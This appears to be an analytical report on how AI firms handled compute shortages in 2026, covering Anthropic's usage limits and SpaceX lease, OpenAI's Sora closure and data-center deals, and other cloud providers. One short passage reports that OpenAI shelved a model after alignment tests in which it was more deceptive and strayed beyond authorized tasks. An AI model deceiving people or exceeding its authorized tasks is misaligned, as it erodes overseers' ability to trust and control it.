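In May, Anthropic planned to let subscribers use outside tools again, but with a separate monthly credit, starting at $20 for Pro users. It paused the plan just before the June 15 start date, as a price war with OpenAI loomed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026). Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirmed that such tools still drew on ordinary subscription limits.

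Around April 22, Anthropic's pricing page began showing Claude Code as unavailable on the $20 Pro plan, which meant subscribers would need to pay at least $100 a month for it. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups and that existing subscribers would keep access.

Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, doubted this explanation because everyone he had talked to was seeing the new page. Anthropic restored the page within hours. Avasare then said that changing the page for everyone had been a mistake, but did not say the test was over. So Anthropic did try removing Claude Code from some new Pro accounts, but never removed it from existing customers' accounts.

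Avasare said that people now used Claude very differently and that "our current plans weren't built for this," but he did not say that Anthropic lacked chips. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown*, he explained that Anthropic had designed the $100 and $200 Max plans for heavy chat use, before Claude Code. Willison thought Anthropic was simply trying to increase its revenue. An OpenAI engineering lead responded by promising that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would stay on its free and $20 plans, writing, "We have the compute and efficient models to support it."

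The Information reported that Anthropic had also moved its enterprise plans to usage-based pricing, and one analyst estimated that heavy users' costs could triple. Higher prices reduce demand when chips are scarce, but they also make sense for any company whose customers have started using many more tokens.

### Renting Colossus 1

By May, Anthropic had ordered a large amount of compute, but most of it would arrive too late to help. In early April it had signed an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for 5 GW, which would start to come online in 2027. Later that month it signed a deal with Amazon for up to another 5 GW. Nearly 1 GW of that would be ready by the end of 2026, only about a tenth of the two deals' combined capacity. Anthropic also had a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia that included $30 billion of capacity in Microsoft's cloud, and it was investing $50 billion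 in American data centers with Fluidstack.

On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis owned by Musk's SpaceX. Anthropic would get more than 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within a month. Even if all the GPUs were H100s, they would equal about an eighth of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. SpaceX could deliver so quickly because it had built Colossus 1 for its own chatbot, Grok, which had too few users to use all its capacity.

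The price became public two weeks later, when SpaceX filed the prospectus for its stock listing. Under the terms quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity came online. That is $15 billion a year, or nearly $45 billion in total, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported.

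The $15 billion covers more than Colossus 1. The filing shows that the deal also includes capacity at a second site, Colossus II. Divided by Colossus 1's 300 megawatts alone, the payment would be $50 million per megawatt, while Dylan Patel estimates that labs pay $10 million to $15 million. Before the filing, one analyst had estimated that Colossus 1 would bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, or $10 million to $13 million per megawatt, which fits Patel's range. The rest of the money presumably pays for chips at Colossus II, and perhaps for getting them quickly.

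Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. This removes much of the danger of overbuying that Amodei had described. If Anthropic cancelled, it would owe about $3.75 billion for the notice period, far less than the rent for the remaining years. However, SpaceX can take the chips back if it needs them for its own models, and Anthropic might then struggle to replace them in three months.

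By October, Anthropic had signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, Forlini reports, nearly three times the total in the May filing. Anthropic evidently still expected to need much more compute, even though its growth had slowed.

### Usage limits after May

Anthropic loosened its usage limits in three ways on the day it announced the SpaceX deal. It doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise customers, and stopped tightening them at peak hours for Pro and Max accounts. It also let businesses send many more requests to its Opus models through the API. The company said the SpaceX agreement and its other recent compute deals made these changes possible.

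A week later, on May 13, Anthropic raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50%. *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (Anthropic, 2026) described the increase as temporary, but the company kept extending it. With the fourth extension, on August 18, it said it hoped to make the higher limits permanent. It also warned that strong demand might make capacity tight over the following weeks, according to *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026).

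Anthropic eventually kept half of the increase. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes its August 29 announcement that, from September 14, weekly limits would be permanently 25% above the old standard. A subscriber who could use 100 units a week before May could use 150 over the summer and 125 afterward, a 17% cut from the summer level.

This roughly fits the hardware view, in which limits loosen when chips arrive and tighten again as demand catches up. But the evidence is mixed, because the new standard limits were still higher than the old ones. Anthropic also did not blame capacity when it announced the cut, and it may have found the summer limits too expensive.

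Anthropic eased its limits further in the autumn. On October 7, it added monthly API credits to its Max, Team and $200 Ultra plans. By October 30, it was dropping the five-hour cap for verified Ultra subscribers, though their weekly allowance stayed the same (EconoTimes, *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*, 2026). A five-hour cap mainly prevents short bursts of heavy use, so Anthropic probably would not have removed it for its heaviest subscribers if its chips had still been overloaded every weekday morning.

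Anthropic still treated access to compute as a major risk in its October prospectus. It told investors that its models depended on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and that the market for compute was "intensely competitive". Its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell AI products. Anthropic warned that they might "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learned about its business to compete with it. A company has to list such risks before it sells shares, so the warning does not mean Anthropic was short of chips that month.

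To depend less on these suppliers, Anthropic has started a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners will find the land and power, run the data centers, and lease the computing capacity to Anthropic. Anthropic began signing agreements around September 30 and expects the program to provide a growing share of its compute.

### Which changes the shortage caused

The table applies the four questions from the previous section to Anthropic's main restrictions. It also includes the company's April decision to offer Mythos, then its newest and largest model, only to selected large firms. Some observers suspected that Anthropic lacked the chips for a wider release, while the company said it was worried about the model's hacking abilities.

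| Restriction | Did Anthropic cite demand or capacity? | Did it say where the capacity would go? | Did it ease the limit when chips arrived? | Is there another good explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter peak-hour limits | Yes | No | Yes, for Claude Code | No |
| No third-party tools on subscriptions | Yes | Yes, to its own products and API | By June, for unclear reasons | Yes, the tools cost more than users paid |
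| Claude Code test on Pro accounts | No | No | Unclear | Yes, the plan was too cheap for agents |
| Limited release of Mythos | No | No | Unclear | Yes, security |

Only the peak-hour limits were clearly a response to a shortage. Scarce capacity probably contributed to the restriction on outside tools, but Anthropic would have had reason to charge more for their use even without a shortage. The Pro test and the limited release of Mythos are weak evidence of a shortage.

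Even for the peak-hour limits, the timing does not exactly match the arrival of new chips. Anthropic removed the limits on the day it announced the Colossus 1 deal, when SpaceX still had up to a month to deliver all the chips. Some GPUs may already have been running, or Anthropic may have been willing to use up its reserves once it knew that more were coming. It also had commercial reasons to act that day. It was hosting a developer conference, and when it first capped peak use, OpenAI had promised to double its own limits.

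Anthropic could also have served more customers with the chips it already had. It was spending about four times as much on research and development as on serving tokens, so moving a tenth of the research compute to customers would have increased serving capacity by about 40%, if the chips were interchangeable. Subscribers therefore ran into limits in March partly because Anthropic reserves compute for model development.

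## What OpenAI cut, delayed and bought

In April 2026, OpenAI was so short of compute that its executives were choosing between products. It still presented itself to developers as the lab with compute to spare, and promised to keep Codex on its free and $20 plans. On March 24, executives had announced the end of Sora, OpenAI's video service. OpenAI had several other reasons to close Sora, so the shortage may explain only part of that decision.

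### The closure of Sora

Sora turned written descriptions into short videos. OpenAI previewed the model in February 2024, and in September 2025 it released an app that let people share clips and appear in them. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Less than six months later, OpenAI said it would shut down the service. The app and website closed on April 26, and OpenAI scheduled the API to close on September 24, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

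OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate its staff and computing resources on fewer things, Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. In a statement to The Verge, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a spokesperson said the Sora researchers would now work on simulating the physical world for robotics "as we focus and compute demand grows".

The closure ended a deal with Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for AI videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands. The investment would have covered about one week of OpenAI's expected compute spending in 2026.

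By the time OpenAI closed Sora, many of its users had already left. *Why Sora failed* (Asplund, 2026) estimates that monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1 million in February. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell by more than half. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) attributes some of the decline to the restrictions OpenAI introduced after people made fake videos of celebrities. Competitors had also overtaken Sora 2 Pro, which ranked 19th on one leaderboard of video generators, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google.

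The figures for Sora's running cost are outsiders' estimates, and they differ widely. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* puts Sora's losses at roughly $1 million a day. Asplund puts the cost of generating video at $15 million a day, with each ten-second clip costing about $1.30 and taking about 40 minutes of GPU time.

The higher estimate is hard to believe. At $1.30 a clip, $15 million a day would pay for about 11.5 million clips. Even at Sora's peak, every daily user would have had to make 11 or 12 of them, more than twice the free allowance of about five. Generating them would also have kept about 320,000 GPUs running around the clock, more than the 220,000 in Colossus 1.

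At the same cost per clip, $1 million a day would pay for about 770,000 clips and occupy about 21,000 GPUs, which is much more plausible for an app with fewer than 500,000 daily users. Sora's actual computing cost was probably somewhat higher, because the $1 million is a loss after revenue. On this estimate, closing Sora saved OpenAI only about 1% of its compute spending.

OpenAI may have saved more by not building Sora's successor. The Sora team had proposed training a new model to make videos inside ChatGPT. OpenAI decided that training another video model would cost too much and gave up video generation altogether. ChatGPT has far more users than Sora ever had, so running the new model could also have taken far more compute than running the old one.

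Closing Sora was part of a wider turn toward coding and business customers. The week before, Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications, had told employees that the company was pausing its "side quests". Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* linked the change to a possible stock listing. Sora was unprofitable and had drawn complaints from celebrities' estates, so closing it removed losses and legal trouble that might have worried investors.

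OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a more technical reason for dropping Sora in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree", meaning that OpenAI builds its video models very differently from its GPT language models, and said it was hard to sustain both when compute was limited. Sora had also lost much of its audience. OpenAI kept investing in image generation, which was very popular in ChatGPT and runs on the same technology as the GPT models.

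The closure of Sora passes the first two of the test's four questions, because OpenAI cited compute when it announced the closure and had reportedly already moved Sora's chips to a new model, code-named Spud, for coding and business products. The third question, whether the limit eased when new chips arrived, does not really apply to a permanent closure. The closure fails the fourth because falling use, losses and legal risk also explain the decision well.

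The shortage therefore probably contributed to the decision but was not the main cause. With plenty of chips, OpenAI could easily have run the service for another year, since it used only about 1% of the compute budget, or let the team try again inside ChatGPT. The shortage made OpenAI choose sooner, but a successful video app would probably have survived, as image generation did.

### Other products and prices

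OpenAI's customers were using far more compute by the time it made these choices. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's API traffic rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March 2026. At that pace, traffic would grow about ninefold in a year, while OpenAI's computing capacity had been roughly quadrupling. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the API is only part of OpenAI's business and newer chips and software can produce more tokens for the same cost. They still help explain why Sarah Friar was looking for more capacity.

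Friar spoke in general terms about shelving projects, while Brockman named OpenAI's top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems for its user. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI was "not even going to have enough compute" for those two, so it could not possibly support all the other uses people wanted, including creative expression and entertainment. He also said that deciding how to divide compute within the company was becoming more painful.

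OpenAI also moved oversight of safety and security from Sam Altman to other executives so that he could concentrate on raising money and finding data centers and other computing resources, Axios reported, citing The Information.

OpenAI cut back two other consumer projects in March. It stopped trying to handle purchases in ChatGPT and decided to help people browse for products instead, Axios reported. It also halted a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, according to Asplund.

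Neither change is good evidence of a shortage. Processing a payment takes very little AI compute, so dropping purchases would have freed staff more than chips. Adult mode might have increased use of ChatGPT, and so its need for compute, but it also carried risks to OpenAI's reputation. Both decisions make sense for a company that wants to look businesslike before it sells shares. Giving up video was the only March cut that clearly saved scarce compute.

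The price changes were more closely connected to compute. In early April, OpenAI switched from per-message to per-token pricing for businesses using Codex. Under the old system, a message that started an agent working for hours could cost no more than one that corrected a line of code.

On April 9, OpenAI introduced a $100-a-month plan for heavy Codex users, priced between its $20 and $200 plans. It also adjusted the $20 plan to favor many short sessions spread over the week instead of a few intensive ones. Like Anthropic's peak-hour limits, this change could have reduced the number of chips needed at busy times.

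However, the $100 plan also gave heavy users a reason to pay five times as much, which OpenAI would have wanted even if it had idle chips. The new prices probably helped with the shortage, but it seems likely that any lab selling coding agents would eventually have made similar changes.

About two weeks later, OpenAI promised to keep Codex on its cheaper plans. The company still didn't have enough compute for everything it wanted to do, but it had chosen coding as one of the uses to protect.

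### A model delayed for safety

At least one delay at OpenAI came from safety concerns rather than a lack of chips. The company planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 28). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

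The delay fails the first question of the test for a compute shortage, because OpenAI attributed it to safety at the time. OpenAI's release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November also fits that explanation. If the company had lacked the chips to serve a new model in October, it would probably have struggled to serve another one a few weeks later.

### The dropped expansion in Abilene

In the month OpenAI decided to close Sora to save compute, news came out that it had turned down a chance to get more. Since mid-2025, it had been discussing an expansion of its data center in Abilene, Texas, with Oracle, which runs the site's cloud service, and Crusoe, which builds it. The expansion would have increased the site's capacity from about 1.2 GW to 2 GW, according to Tom's Hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported on March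 7 that the companies had dropped the plan after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs.

Two days later, Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect". It said two buildings were fully operational and that it had finished leasing sites for its broader commitment to supply OpenAI with 4.5 GW. Tom's Hardware (2026) pointed out that Oracle did not say whether the companies had dropped the Abilene expansion.

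Meta soon considered leasing the expansion site, and Nvidia helped arrange its talks with Crusoe. On March 27, Crusoe announced that it was working with Microsoft on two new buildings and a power plant next to OpenAI's campus, as Fortune (2026) reported. A lack of industry demand therefore can't explain why OpenAI withdrew.

TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to put its next generation of chips somewhere else. This is plausible because OpenAI secured more than 3 GW of future US capacity in the 90 days to April 29, compared with the 0.8 GW it passed up in Abilene. It was choosing among sites, and a site that would not be ready for years would not have relieved the shortage that spring.

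OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its newest model in April, at the existing Abilene site, where six more buildings were due to open during 2026. But Tom's Hardware also described slowdowns at other data centers that Oracle was preparing for OpenAI, so OpenAI could not count on all of its planned capacity arriving on time.

### New sites and suppliers

On August 17, OpenAI made its largest new agreement, a 20-year lease of a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own the campus on and around the site of a former uranium plant. OpenAI (2026) puts the campus at about 8 GW, counting only the power for the computers. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) puts it at 10 GW because at least that much new energy infrastructure will support the site. Even 8 GW is more than four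 times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

The first 0.8 GW, a small part of the total, should be ready in 2028, largely because it can use existing power infrastructure. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and construction will continue through 2032. Permits, environmental reviews and financing could still delay it.

OpenAI will start paying rent only as completed capacity becomes available, so it won't pay for unfinished buildings if construction runs late. It still has to commit to the site for 20 years, but Nvidia took on part of that risk by providing credit support for the first 4.25 GW.

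The campus will use only Nvidia's chips, but OpenAI can replace them as better ones appear. According to DataCenterNews, Nvidia expects each generation of equipment there to have about 1.5 million GPUs. OpenAI is therefore securing land and power for much longer than the useful life of any one set of chips.

OpenAI also bought 457 megawatts of capacity that will use AMD's chips. On November 16, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply it for six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). The first part should be ready in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. TensorWave is the first specialist AI cloud company that OpenAI and AMD have publicly named as a provider under their partnership. The agreement is much smaller than the Ohio project, but OpenAI should have all of the capacity around when the first Ohio buildings open.

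Oracle's chips will fill a Stargate site in New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will provide about 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, nearly three times the computing capacity of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

| Site or supplier | Planned capacity | Timetable | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Partly open, with more buildings due in 2026 | Companies dropped an expansion to about 2 GW |
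| New Mexico | 5.1 million H100-equivalents | Projected for the end of 2028 | Under construction |
| Pike County, Ohio | About 8 GW | First 0.8 GW in 2028, construction through 2032 | OpenAI signed a 20-year lease |
| TensorWave, several US sites | 0.457 GW | First part in early to mid-2027, all by early 2028 | OpenAI signed a six-year contract |

The two contracts that OpenAI signed in August and November could not provide any chips in 2026. They are evidence of how much compute the company expected to need later, and only indirect evidence of how short of compute it was at the time.

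### Higher targets for 2030

In January 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. On April 29, 2026, it said it had already passed that milestone. "Secured" capacity includes unbuilt data centers, so OpenAI did not necessarily have 10 GW of working chips. Its total capacity had been only 1.9 GW four months earlier.

On April 23, Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026) described a company graphic that showed just over 8 GW identified toward the same goal and a longer-term target of 30 GW by 2030. OpenAI is unlikely to have secured another 2 GW within six days, so either the graphic was out of date or "identified" and "secured" meant different things.

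Thirty gigawatts would be almost 16 times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. To reach that target by the end of 2030, capacity would have to grow by about 74% a year, more slowly than in 2024 and 2025, when it tripled each year.

OpenAI's spending plans rose during the year. In February, it told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, which it presented as a more moderate target. By July it had raised the projection to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. In a company presentation that month, OpenAI put spending at $856 billion, 43% above the February figure. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that OpenAI counted "computing power and infrastructure" in the presentation, while the earlier target covered compute. Some of the increase may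 therefore come from a broader definition.

The extra money might also buy no extra compute. If OpenAI's power capacity grew steadily from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to 30 GW at the end of 2030, it would use about 52 gigawatt-years (one gigawatt-year is a gigawatt of capacity for a year) over those five years. At Dylan Patel's estimate of $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, that would cost $520 billion to $780 billion.

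The $600 billion and $750 billion figures both fall within this range, and $856 billion is somewhat above it. For the same 52 gigawatt-years, OpenAI would pay an average of $11.5 million per megawatt under the February plan and $16.4 million under the July presentation. The higher projection could reflect more capacity, higher prices or a broader definition, and the published totals don't show how much each contributes.

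### Brockman's $50 billion

On May 5, Brockman testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). OpenAI had spent about $30 million in 2017.

Brockman's figure is high for a company on a smooth path to 30 GW. On that path, OpenAI would have about 3.3 GW at the end of 2026 and average 2.6 GW over the year, which would cost $26 billion to $39 billion at Patel's prices. If its power tripled again, to 5.7 GW, it would average about 3.8 GW, which would cost $38 billion to $57 billion. Brockman's figure therefore fits another year of tripling, but it would also fit slower growth if OpenAI was paying higher prices or paying for some capacity in advance.

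The July projections cover several years, so they don't show whether Brockman's figure of $50 billion for 2026 is right. If OpenAI spends that much in 2026, the $856 billion total leaves an average of about $200 billion a year for 2027 through 2030, four times the 2026 amount. Under the February target, the average would have been about $138 billion.

### Doubts about 2027

In November, candidates who wanted to restrict data centers did well in the US midterm elections. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported on November 6 that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise the capacity it expected for 2027.

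The same day, Friar told CNBC that OpenAI would go ahead with its US expansion. She said the company would build relationships with communities "so we can get the compute we need" (Reuters, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*, 2026). OpenAI also promised to stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials when it discusses new sites.

Friar's statement does not rule out a lower figure for 2027, because OpenAI could continue every project and still expect some to open late. If OpenAI lowered its forecast because of local opposition, that would support the hardware view's claim that supply is slow to arrive. But OpenAI's revenue had also stopped growing that autumn, so a smaller plan would not by itself show whether slow supply or flat revenue was limiting the company.

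## How other developers responded

Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of their chips, so they can only divide up what their suppliers deliver. Google, Microsoft and Amazon own theirs, and in 2026 they had to decide how much to use themselves and how much to rent to cloud customers, some of which were competing labs. Google and Microsoft both said they could have sold more cloud services with more chips. xAI, by contrast, had a data center with more capacity than its own chatbot could use. Chinese labs were short of compute partly because American law restricts their access to it.

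### Google

Google has more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 4 million were probably running. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to Google Cloud. This half includes the chips it rents out and businesses' use of its Gemini models. The other half supports DeepMind and older kinds of AI, such as content recommendation systems.

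Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's research and models use slightly less than half of Google's 4 million working H100-equivalents, or a little under 2 million. OpenAI had about 1.7 million. So although Google owns far more chips than OpenAI rents, DeepMind may not have had more compute than OpenAI.

On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), held on April 29, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that he divides scarce capacity among the company's projects and customers by starting with what DeepMind needs to develop and train frontier models, because "it's a foundation for everything we do". Google then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud. Pichai said the company was "compute constrained in the near term" and that Cloud's revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand.

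Anthropic also sets aside compute for research before it serves customers. But Google's customers include other AI labs such as Anthropic, which warned in its prospectus that suppliers might put their own needs first. Pichai's answer suggests that this risk is real, at least for capacity Google has not already promised.

Pichai did not say how much revenue Google had lost, but Cloud's order backlog gives some idea of the pressure. Customers had signed contracts worth $462 billion by the end of March, nearly twice as much as three months earlier. Google expected to turn just over half of that into revenue within two years, which works out to about $29 billion a quarter. Cloud's revenue in the first quarter was $20 billion. To deliver what it had already sold, Google would need an average quarter more than 40% larger than that one, before counting any new customers. (The backlog includes some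 sales of chips, which don't use Google's data centers.)

Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that Cloud's year-over-year revenue growth rose from 63% in the first quarter to 82% in the second. This supports his account, since a company that had been turning customers away would grow faster once it had more chips, but stronger demand or higher prices could also explain the faster growth.

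Google could not quickly relieve the shortage by spending more. In April it raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by only $5 billion, to between $180 billion and $190 billion, to include an acquisition. It expected a "significant" increase in 2027. In the meantime, it used its existing chips more efficiently. After moving its AI search features to Gemini 3, it cut the cost of their core responses by more than 30%.

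Although it was short of compute, Google began offering its TPUs to a few customers for use in their own data centers. Pichai said that some customers, such as financial trading firms, want the chips on their own premises, and that larger production runs lower Google's costs. The sales would also make sense if Google were short of buildings and power as well as chips, because these customers provide their own buildings and power. But Google expected nearly all the revenue in 2027, so the sales are weak evidence about its capacity in April.

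### Microsoft and GitHub Copilot

Microsoft gave up some cloud sales to supply its own products with GPUs. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that Azure, the company's cloud business, could have grown by more than 40% in earlier quarters if it had received all the newly installed GPUs (investingLive, 2026). Microsoft instead divided them among Azure, its Copilot assistants and internal work, presumably because it expected its own products to be worth more in the long run than the lost cloud sales.

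Hood's estimate assumes that customers would have bought all the extra capacity, which outsiders can't check. The estimate also gave Microsoft a convenient explanation for slower growth when investors were worried about demand. But Microsoft added a gigawatt of capacity in the first three months of 2026, more than half of OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft Q3 FY 2026 Earnings Show Cloud Growth, With Capacity Still Tight*. Microsoft also cut the time between receiving a GPU and putting it to work by nearly 20%, and increased the output of its most-used Copilot models by 40%. Even so, managers expected to remain short of capacity through the end of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*.

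Microsoft's own products were also short of computing capacity. Its subsidiary GitHub, where programmers store and share code, sells a coding assistant called GitHub Copilot. Copilot was one of the products that received GPUs Azure could have rented out, but GitHub still rationed it twice in April.

The first restrictions came on April 10. In *Enforcing new limits and retiring Opus 4.6 Fast from Copilot Pro+* (2026), GitHub attributed them to "high concurrency and intense usage", meaning that some customers ran many demanding tasks at once. GitHub accepted that customers might have good reasons to do this but said it significantly strained shared infrastructure. It introduced one limit to keep the whole service reliable and another for particular models or families of models. The Decoder notes that customers who reached a limit had to wait or switch to another model.

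Ten days later, GitHub stopped accepting new customers for its Pro, Pro+ and Student plans, saying the pause would help it serve existing customers. It also tightened usage limits for individuals and removed Anthropic's Opus models from the Pro plan. Opus 4.7 remained available on Pro+, which cost $39 a month and had more than five times Pro's usage limits. GitHub (2026) said in a separate notice that customers who disliked the changes could cancel and pay nothing for April.

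*Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* (Willison, 2026) quotes GitHub's explanation that long, parallel agent sessions "regularly consume far more resources than the original plan structure was built to support". Anthropic gave almost the same reason that month for testing a higher price for Claude Code. This reason applies whether or not chips are scarce.

The pause in sign-ups is better evidence of a shortage. If GitHub had only been losing money on heavy users, it could have capped their use and kept selling to light users, who were probably profitable. Instead, it turned away light users too. But a company preparing to replace its subscription plans might also pause sales, so the evidence is not conclusive.

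Some of the shortage may have been at Anthropic, which was rationing Claude that month. Opus models run on capacity that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners provides. GitHub did not say whether it removed Opus because of capacity or price. Other sellers of coding tools also changed their plans. In March, Windsurf had replaced its credits with daily and weekly quotas and charged API prices for any extra use.

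By the autumn GitHub had moved from limiting usage to charging for it, as Lennart Heim had expected AI companies to do. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that GitHub had started billing for agent features by usage and that customers' credit consumption had more than doubled. GitHub has much less reason to turn heavy users away once they pay for what they use, as long as it can get the chips.

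Azure's growth also sped up, with revenue rising 48% in the September quarter, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). But Microsoft's capital expenditure was $45.2 billion, less than the $50 billion or more it had forecast. Microsoft may have spent less because chips or buildings were delivered late, which would prolong the shortage. It may also have decided to be more careful, which would suggest that it had become less worried about the shortage.

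### Amazon and Meta

Amazon supplies a large part of Anthropic's compute. Its Project Rainier campus in Indiana provided Anthropic with Trainium2 chips equivalent to around 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Amazon also signed a cloud agreement with OpenAI in February 2026, two months before its next large deal with Anthropic.

Amazon committed a great deal of capacity to outside labs, even though it develops AI models itself. These commitments do not show that it always put customers first. Epoch AI says it knows little about the size of Amazon's own frontier AI work, and without that figure outsiders cannot tell how much compute Amazon kept for itself.

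Meta's decision was different because its researchers compete for chips mainly with the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. These recommendation systems are also large AI models, and they support Meta's main business. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that frontier AI and recommendation systems each used about half of Meta's AI compute.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the 1.7 million OpenAI rented. But half of Meta's total would be only about 1.15 million, and some of its chips were probably not yet installed. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had promised the company's new AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, "industry-leading levels of compute". To keep that promise with its own chips, Meta would have had to take many of them away from its advertising business.

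In late 2025 Meta began signing large deals to rent computing capacity from Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave. These allowed its AI lab to grow without slowing the systems that earn most of Meta's money. The lab's share of Meta's own chips has probably risen as well, because the company made frontier AI a much higher priority late that year.

These contracts make the shortage worse for other buyers. Google, which was turning away cloud business in April, had already agreed to supply Meta, one of DeepMind's main competitors. A company with Meta's profits can reserve capacity long before it needs it, leaving smaller customers to choose from what remains. Meta wanted more compute for one purpose and was unwilling to give up another, so the contracts don't necessarily mean it had too little overall.

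### xAI's spare data center

Musk's xAI, which SpaceX bought in early 2026, had more chips than it could use. Its two large data centers in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1 at about 300,000, so SpaceX gave up more than half of that capacity when it leased the whole site to Anthropic in May.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Axios that Grok never attracted enough users to fill Colossus 1, and that Musk has often built more infrastructure than his products needed. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* adds that OpenAI had taken over capacity originally meant for Musk in 2024, so Anthropic was not the first rival to benefit.

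Axios also cites a report by The Information that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' potential. Even a busy chip runs well below its theoretical peak, and badly written software widens the gap, so the figure does not mean that 89% of the chips were switched off. Axios says it is unclear how much was due to weak demand and how much to inefficient use. Either explanation helps to account for the lease, because better software would have left xAI with even more spare capacity.

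SpaceX also had a financial reason to lease out its chips that spring. It was preparing to go public, and idle chips might have forced it to write down their value by several billion dollars. Leasing them gave it revenue and a well-known customer to show investors. Musk had publicly called Anthropic "misanthropic" in February, but by May he said he was "impressed" by its leaders.

xAI still intended to build frontier models after the lease. It kept most of its work at Colossus 2, which it planned to expand to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents during 2026. That is at least twice the 600,000 to 700,000 that Epoch AI estimates xAI had across all its sites at the end of 2025. By October, however, Anthropic had signed much larger contracts with SpaceX. SpaceX was probably no longer leasing out only spare chips, and some of its new capacity may also go to Anthropic.

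xAI's surplus supports the forecasting view up to a point. It was large enough to increase Anthropic's compute by perhaps 30%, so better forecasts at either company would have avoided much of the trouble.

But the same chips were only about 2% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in use worldwide at the end of 2025. They could ease one lab's shortage without much effect on the market. If many other companies had had idle data centers, GPU rental prices would probably not have risen as they did that spring.

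The lease also shows that spare compute can be slow to reach the company that needs it most. SpaceX had to be willing to help a competitor, and its plans to sell shares gave it a reason to do so that it might not have had a year earlier.

### Chinese labs and American law

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider some chip exports to China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they already needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country.

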